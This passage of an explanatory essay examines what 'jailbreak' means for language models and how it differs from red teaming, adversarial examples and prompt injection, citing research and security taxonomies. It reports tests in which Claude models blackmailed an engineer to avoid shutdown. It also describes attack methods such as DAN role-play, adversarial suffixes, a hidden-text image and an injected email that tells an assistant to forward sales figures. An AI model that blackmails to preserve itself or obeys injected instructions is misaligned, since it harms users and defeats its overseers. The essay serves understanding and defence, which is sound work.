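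The second of these resembles a fence with a gap. Competing objectives fit the cage picture much less well, because the developer trained the model to be both helpful and cautious, and the jailbreak succeeds when helpfulness outweighs caution. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this account a "prominent hypothesis" and described the specific reasons for some failures as insufficiently understood.

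*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent experiments that put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The experiments bear on the same question of whether good behaviour carries over to situations that the training did not cover, although they were not jailbreak tests, since no user was trying to extract a forbidden answer.

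The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers also tried a quite different set of examples, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. This set worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct.

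Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's earlier safety training had left gaps because it consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests asked the model to act on its own with software tools. They think a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining in situations where it has had little safety training, which is close to the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described. Kutasov and colleagues thought narrow fixes were still useful, such as training a model directly against a particular jailbreak.

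Safety training can be a shallow patch or something more like a general disposition, and the choice of examples makes a large difference. Despite the successes, the question remains open even at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. His team has moved towards more immediate safety work, partly because it needs to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

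### Whether a jailbreak reveals the true model

Some users describe jailbreaking as liberation. They speak of "delobotomizing" a model, as if safety training had damaged a mind that the right prompt could restore, and the DAN prompt itself described an AI that had escaped its confines. This picture is partly right, because safety training does suppress answers that a pretrained model would have given. But DAN was a character that the prompt instructed ChatGPT to play, rather than one that users uncovered.

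The popular image of the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask, is a darker version of the same idea. In this view, the model has its own aims and plays the assistant only while that serves them. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that a model is more like an operating system, which runs characters but has no aims. They say their account develops earlier work, including that of Shanahan and others, who in 2023 treated a chatbot's conversation as role play.

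The evidence counts against the strongest form of the shoggoth view. Outside a conversation, a trained model usually continues text much as a pretrained one does, without showing any coherent goals. When Marks and his co-authors started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they found it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged it. A user might take such an answer for a confession, but the model had most likely repeated a familiar plot. Still, they remain unsure which view is closest to the truth, and they think the answer may change as developers do more of their training after pretraining.

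Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between the Claude character and the underlying model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. The researchers attribute the misbehaviour to the model drifting away from the Claude character and drawing on what it has learned about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, so although the gap may look like a mask slipping, training could also change what lay behind the mask.

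Others have objected to "jailbreak" for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that it places too little blame on developers. If pressing some combination of buttons made a phone destroy the world, they argue, nobody would call that jailbreaking the phone. In their view, a researcher who gets a chatbot to threaten people has done nothing improper and has shown that the system was never safe, and such a model should be called "misaligned". Defenders of "jailbreak" reply that the word already had a fitting sense in computing, that of overcoming limits someone deliberately built into a system.

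The objection is strongest when a chatbot turns hostile unprompted. A successful jailbreak shows that the developer's safeguards failed, but by itself it shows little about how the model behaves with users who aren't trying to break those safeguards. No user asked for blackmail in the blackmail tests, so those tests are better evidence of misalignment than a villain the user wrote into the prompt.

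## How a jailbreak differs from red teaming, adversarial examples and prompt injection

Writers often use "jailbreak" alongside three other terms, and sometimes as a synonym for them, although the four terms refer to different kinds of things. Red teaming is the activity of attacking a system to find its faults. An adversarial example is a kind of input, and prompt injection is a kind of attack on an application.

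The noun "jailbreak" can mean a prompt or a successful use of one. People still call a prompt a jailbreak after it stops working, so a collection of a hundred jailbreaks may contain many that no longer work. But a tester who reports three jailbreaks in an afternoon usually means three successes. The verb has only this second sense, because a model that keeps refusing has not been jailbroken.

### Red teaming

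The "red" in "red teaming" comes from Cold War games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US military in the early 1960s. A red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. People in computer security later adopted the term "red team" for people who attack an organisation's systems at its request. A glossary that US federal agencies use for computer security describes a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary. Without that permission, much of the same work would be illegal.

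Researchers were red teaming language models before ChatGPT existed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and a separate program to flag offensive replies, and found tens of thousands. The chatbot also repeated private information from its training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own.

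That August, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from models of several sizes, and they released 38,961 of these attacks. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but plain language models did not. Crowdworkers were red teaming the plain models too, but had little to jailbreak, because those models had no safety training and could give a harmful reply without the crowdworker having to overcome a refusal.

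A red team may look for jailbreaks, but also for many other problems, such as a model treating some groups worse than others, leaking personal data, or giving dangerous help to someone who simply asks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

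A jailbreaker doesn't need the developer's permission. The people who got round ChatGPT's refusals in its first week didn't have to ask OpenAI, and many were doing it for fun. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, first posted in 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people from a broad range of backgrounds about how and why they attack language models. They called this activity "red teaming in the wild", using "red teaming" for work that doesn't require a mandate. They described it as a largely manual search for a model's limits, carried out without malicious intent and with help from a community. They also described an "alchemist" mindset, because practitioners often tried things without a theory of why they would work.

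The study looked for people who attack models without malice, so it cannot show how common malice is among jailbreakers. It does show that "red teaming" has come to be used more loosely, as "jailbreak" has, moving from a commissioned exercise to something a hobbyist can do at home.

Public competitions have further blurred the distinction between red teaming and jailbreaking. Willison (2025), in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose human "red team" consisted of 500 contestants in an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund. The contestants could also be seen as jailbreakers, although they had an invitation and a set of targets, which ChatGPT's launch-week users did not.

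### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make a network misclassify a picture with changes too small for a person to notice.

Let x be an image, y its correct label, and f(x) the label the model gives it. In the usual definition, an adversarial example is a changed image x + d for which f(x + d) ≠ y, where no part of the change d is larger than a small bound, ε.

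The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). An image-recognition network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers changed the pixel values by at most 0.007, which matches the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The result still looked like a panda, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

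Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this by the large number of values in an image. Suppose a model multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an ε of 0.007 raises the total by more than a thousand times m. Real networks are more complicated, but the researchers argued that they behave enough like this sum for many tiny changes to add up.

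The bound on d also means that researchers already know the right label for the changed picture. The picture looks the same to a person, so the label must still be "panda", and a program can count the model's errors without anyone checking the pictures.

A prompt jailbreak has no such limit on how much the input can change. Someone who used DAN added a long role-play script to the question, and another user might rewrite the question completely. There is also no single correct label, because a model can refuse a request or comply with it in countless ways. Whether a reply counts as a success depends on a policy about what the model should refuse, and companies have different policies and revise them.

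A jailbroken model may not have made an error in the ordinary sense. If it explains something dangerous, the explanation may be accurate, and the fault is that it answered. A model that stops refusing may also give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier evaluations had often exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked by counting such replies as successes. Their own scoring also considered whether a reply was specific and convincing enough to help someone with the forbidden task.

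Some researchers use "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Preamble's researchers used the term roughly this way for their hostile instructions to GPT-3. By this definition, most jailbreak prompts are adversarial examples if a forbidden answer counts as a mistake. But the broad definition drops the limit on changes to the input and the known correct answer, which made the narrow definition so useful for measurement.

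The clearest overlap is the adversarial suffix, the seemingly random string that the Copyright Office hesitated over most. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search for such strings. One string could work with many different forbidden requests, and strings found using openly available models also worked on some commercial chatbots. Such a suffix can reasonably be called an adversarial example because, as with the panda, a small addition changes the result while the original input stays recognisable. It can also be called a jailbreak because, like DAN, it produces an answer that the developer wanted the model to withhold.

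In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that research on adversarial attacks has become less rigorous as it has moved from images to language models. Progress was slow during a decade of work on small changes to images, even though the problem was well defined. Attacks on language models are less clearly defined, harder to prevent and harder to evaluate, so the researchers warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

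*The Attacker Moves Second* supports that warning with measurements. Its 14 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When attackers could try repeatedly and adjust their approach, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them. In a chart that Willison describes, 8% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against one defence, while all of the automated, adaptive attacks did. Human contestants defeated every defence. A success rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the attackers tried, as well as on what the testers counted as success.

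### Willison's test for prompt injection

*Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) proposes a test for telling the two apart. Willison complained that people confused the terms, although he doubted that he could still correct the mistake. He defines prompt injection as an attack that works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer. Under his test, if an application doesn't join trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

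He cared about the difference because the two carried different risks. He thought the most common harm from jailbreaking was embarrassment, when someone got a model to write something awful and posted a screenshot. His worst case was a model that helped someone commit a crime they could not otherwise have committed, and he knew of no real example at the time. Prompt injection could do far more damage once an application had access to private data and could act on it. He imagined an assistant that reads and sends its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner a message that instructs the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger.

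The instruction in the stranger's email is not forbidden in itself. The assistant should follow it if the owner gives it, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not make it refuse this one. For the same reason, Willison warned companies against buying a detector trained on known jailbreaks to protect against prompt injection. Such a detector might catch a request for a weapon recipe wrapped in a sentimental story but miss the stranger's email.

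By his test, someone who types a forbidden question into a model with no developer instructions may be jailbreaking it but can't be injecting anything. The test is less useful for identifying prompt injection, because most chatbots join hidden instructions to whatever the user types. Read literally, his condition would cover nearly every attempt to jailbreak a commercial chatbot. For an attack to be prompt injection, the untrusted text also has to override the trusted instructions it is joined to.

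Willison acknowledged that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a good deal. Developers put some of their safety rules in hidden instructions, so a user may jailbreak a chatbot by using prompt injection to override them. He gave the example of ChatGPT's image generator, whose hidden instructions included many restrictions on what it should draw. A jailbreak can also help an injection, for example by getting hostile text past a model meant to detect it.

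Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, changed his mind about the same question. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he explains that he had thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case in which a chatbot breaks its company's terms of service. When he wrote a paper about his competition, he found no agreed definitions and relied on what he took to be the consensus. A discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and the security researcher Kai Greshake persuaded him that he was wrong, as he admits in an earlier version of the post, *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024).

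Schulhoff now defines prompt injection as overriding a developer's instructions with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms. Learn Prompting adds that a jailbreak involves no developer instructions, but this is too strong, because ChatGPT has hidden instructions and DAN, the page's example of a jailbreak, was written for ChatGPT. Schulhoff's example of prompt injection may also be a jailbreak. A website prompts a model to recommend books for a person the user describes, but the user enters an order to threaten the president instead. This overrides the developer's instruction, and if the model was trained to refuse to write threats, it also gets past a safety mechanism.

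*Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), by another researcher, handles such cases better. It describes prompt injection as a technique for attacking applications and jailbreaking as one of an attacker's possible goals. On this view, one act can be both, because an attacker can use injection to jailbreak a model. An attacker can also use injection for another purpose, such as stealing email, or jailbreak a model that isn't part of an application, without any injection.

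Some people now use "prompt injection" in a narrower sense. In 2023 Greshake described indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text reaches a model through something it reads rather than from the user. In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told users of the company's new browser that prompt injection is when attackers hide malicious instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources". His explanation, which Willison quotes with approval, describes only the indirect kind. It would not obviously cover Goodside's original demonstration, where the hostile sentence was part of the text the user entered.

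### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify them

Unlike Willison, the security organisation OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, one in which, as Real Python reports from its 2025 list of risks, the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. This classification suits a list of risks, because an application's developer has to worry about hostile input whatever its purpose. But it also takes "injection" far from its meaning in "SQL injection", since a user who talks a model outside any application out of a refusal has not inserted anything into someone else's command.

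The new edition of the list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), still ranks prompt injection first. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) describes the risk as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour, a description that would fit almost any jailbreak.

Pillar Security attributes the same classification to MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, but the catalogue's own entries are less clear-cut. ATLAS gives *LLM Jailbreak* a separate entry with its own number, and defines it as getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour or guardrails, either with prompts or "by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". Changing a model's weights is not prompt injection, so some jailbreaks under MITRE's definition fall outside that category. The definition also brings the word closer to its iPhone sense, because it includes lasting changes to the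 system itself.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap a great deal in MITRE's catalogue. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, whether or not anyone has joined them to trusted text. *Direct*, its entry for injection by the user, gives generating harmful content as an example purpose. The typical ChatGPT jailbreak is therefore also a prompt injection under MITRE's definitions.

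Technology companies describe the relationship between jailbreaking and prompt injection in different ways. A guide from AWS Labs, which publishes Amazon's open-source projects, reverses OWASP's classification by calling prompt injection a type of jailbreaking. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct and explains that attackers can use a jailbreak to get past safeguards against injection, but IBM's *AI jailbreak* lists prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique.

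The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by who supplies the hostile text. NIST calls an attack by the system's main user a direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output. Direct prompt injection is another, in which the user tries to override the application designer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text arrives through a web page or document that the attacker controls.

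Like Willison, NIST treats prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text. Under NIST's scheme, an attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection, but neither category is a subset of the other. The scheme's weakness is that hostile text on a web page can also get a model to produce forbidden material, which most people would call a jailbreak even though the user did not attempt one.

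### Five cases

The table sorts five cases by these definitions, using "adversarial example" in its narrow sense.

| Case | Red teaming | Adversarial example | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prankster gets a forbidden answer from ChatGPT on launch day | No, as nobody asked for a test | No | Only on a broad definition such as OWASP's | Yes |
| A developer hires someone to attack its model | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
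| A web page hides instructions for an AI assistant | No | No | Yes | Only if the assistant does something it was meant to refuse |
| Someone alters a photograph so that a model mislabels it | No | Yes | No | No |
| A user gets a forbidden answer by accident | No | No | Only on OWASP's definition | In effect, but not in intent |

A prankster and a hired tester may type the same prompt, but in the strict sense only the tester is red teaming, because only the tester has an agreement to do the work. Inie and her co-authors would also count the prankster if the aim was to explore the model's limits. An attack has to succeed to count as a jailbreak, but the tester's work is red teaming even if every attack fails.

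MITRE's *Indirect* describes prompt injection through a separate source of data, such as a website or database, which may target an "unwitting user". A web page containing instructions for an assistant is one example. This case is the least like an iPhone jailbreak, because the iPhone's owner wanted the restrictions gone, whereas the assistant's user wants them to hold and may never learn that the page contained instructions. Those instructions can make the assistant recommend a particular shop without any failure of its safety training. If they make it write something it would normally refuse to write, the attack on the user is also a jailbreak.

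The altered photograph is a simple case when the model only labels pictures, but less so when the model takes both images and text. In October 2023, Goodside gave GPT-4 a seemingly blank white square that contained instructions in off-white lettering, and GPT-4 followed them by mentioning a sale at a cosmetics shop. As with the panda, a person could not see the change, but GPT-4 had read the lettering correctly and obeyed it, so Willison rightly classed the trick as prompt injection. Altered images can also be jailbreaks. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Huang and colleagues made a single image that led a model to comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

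A user who gets past a model's safeguards by accident is the hardest case to classify. OWASP's 2025 entry allows for direct prompt injection by someone who means no harm, so it can cover this user. MITRE's definition of a jailbreak refers to an adversary, and Wei and colleagues wrote of attempts to get forbidden behaviour, so on either account the user has not jailbroken the model. The safeguard still failed, and a developer would want to know about it as much as after a deliberate attack. If the user then posts the wording online so that others can get the same answer, they are using the same text as a jailbreak.
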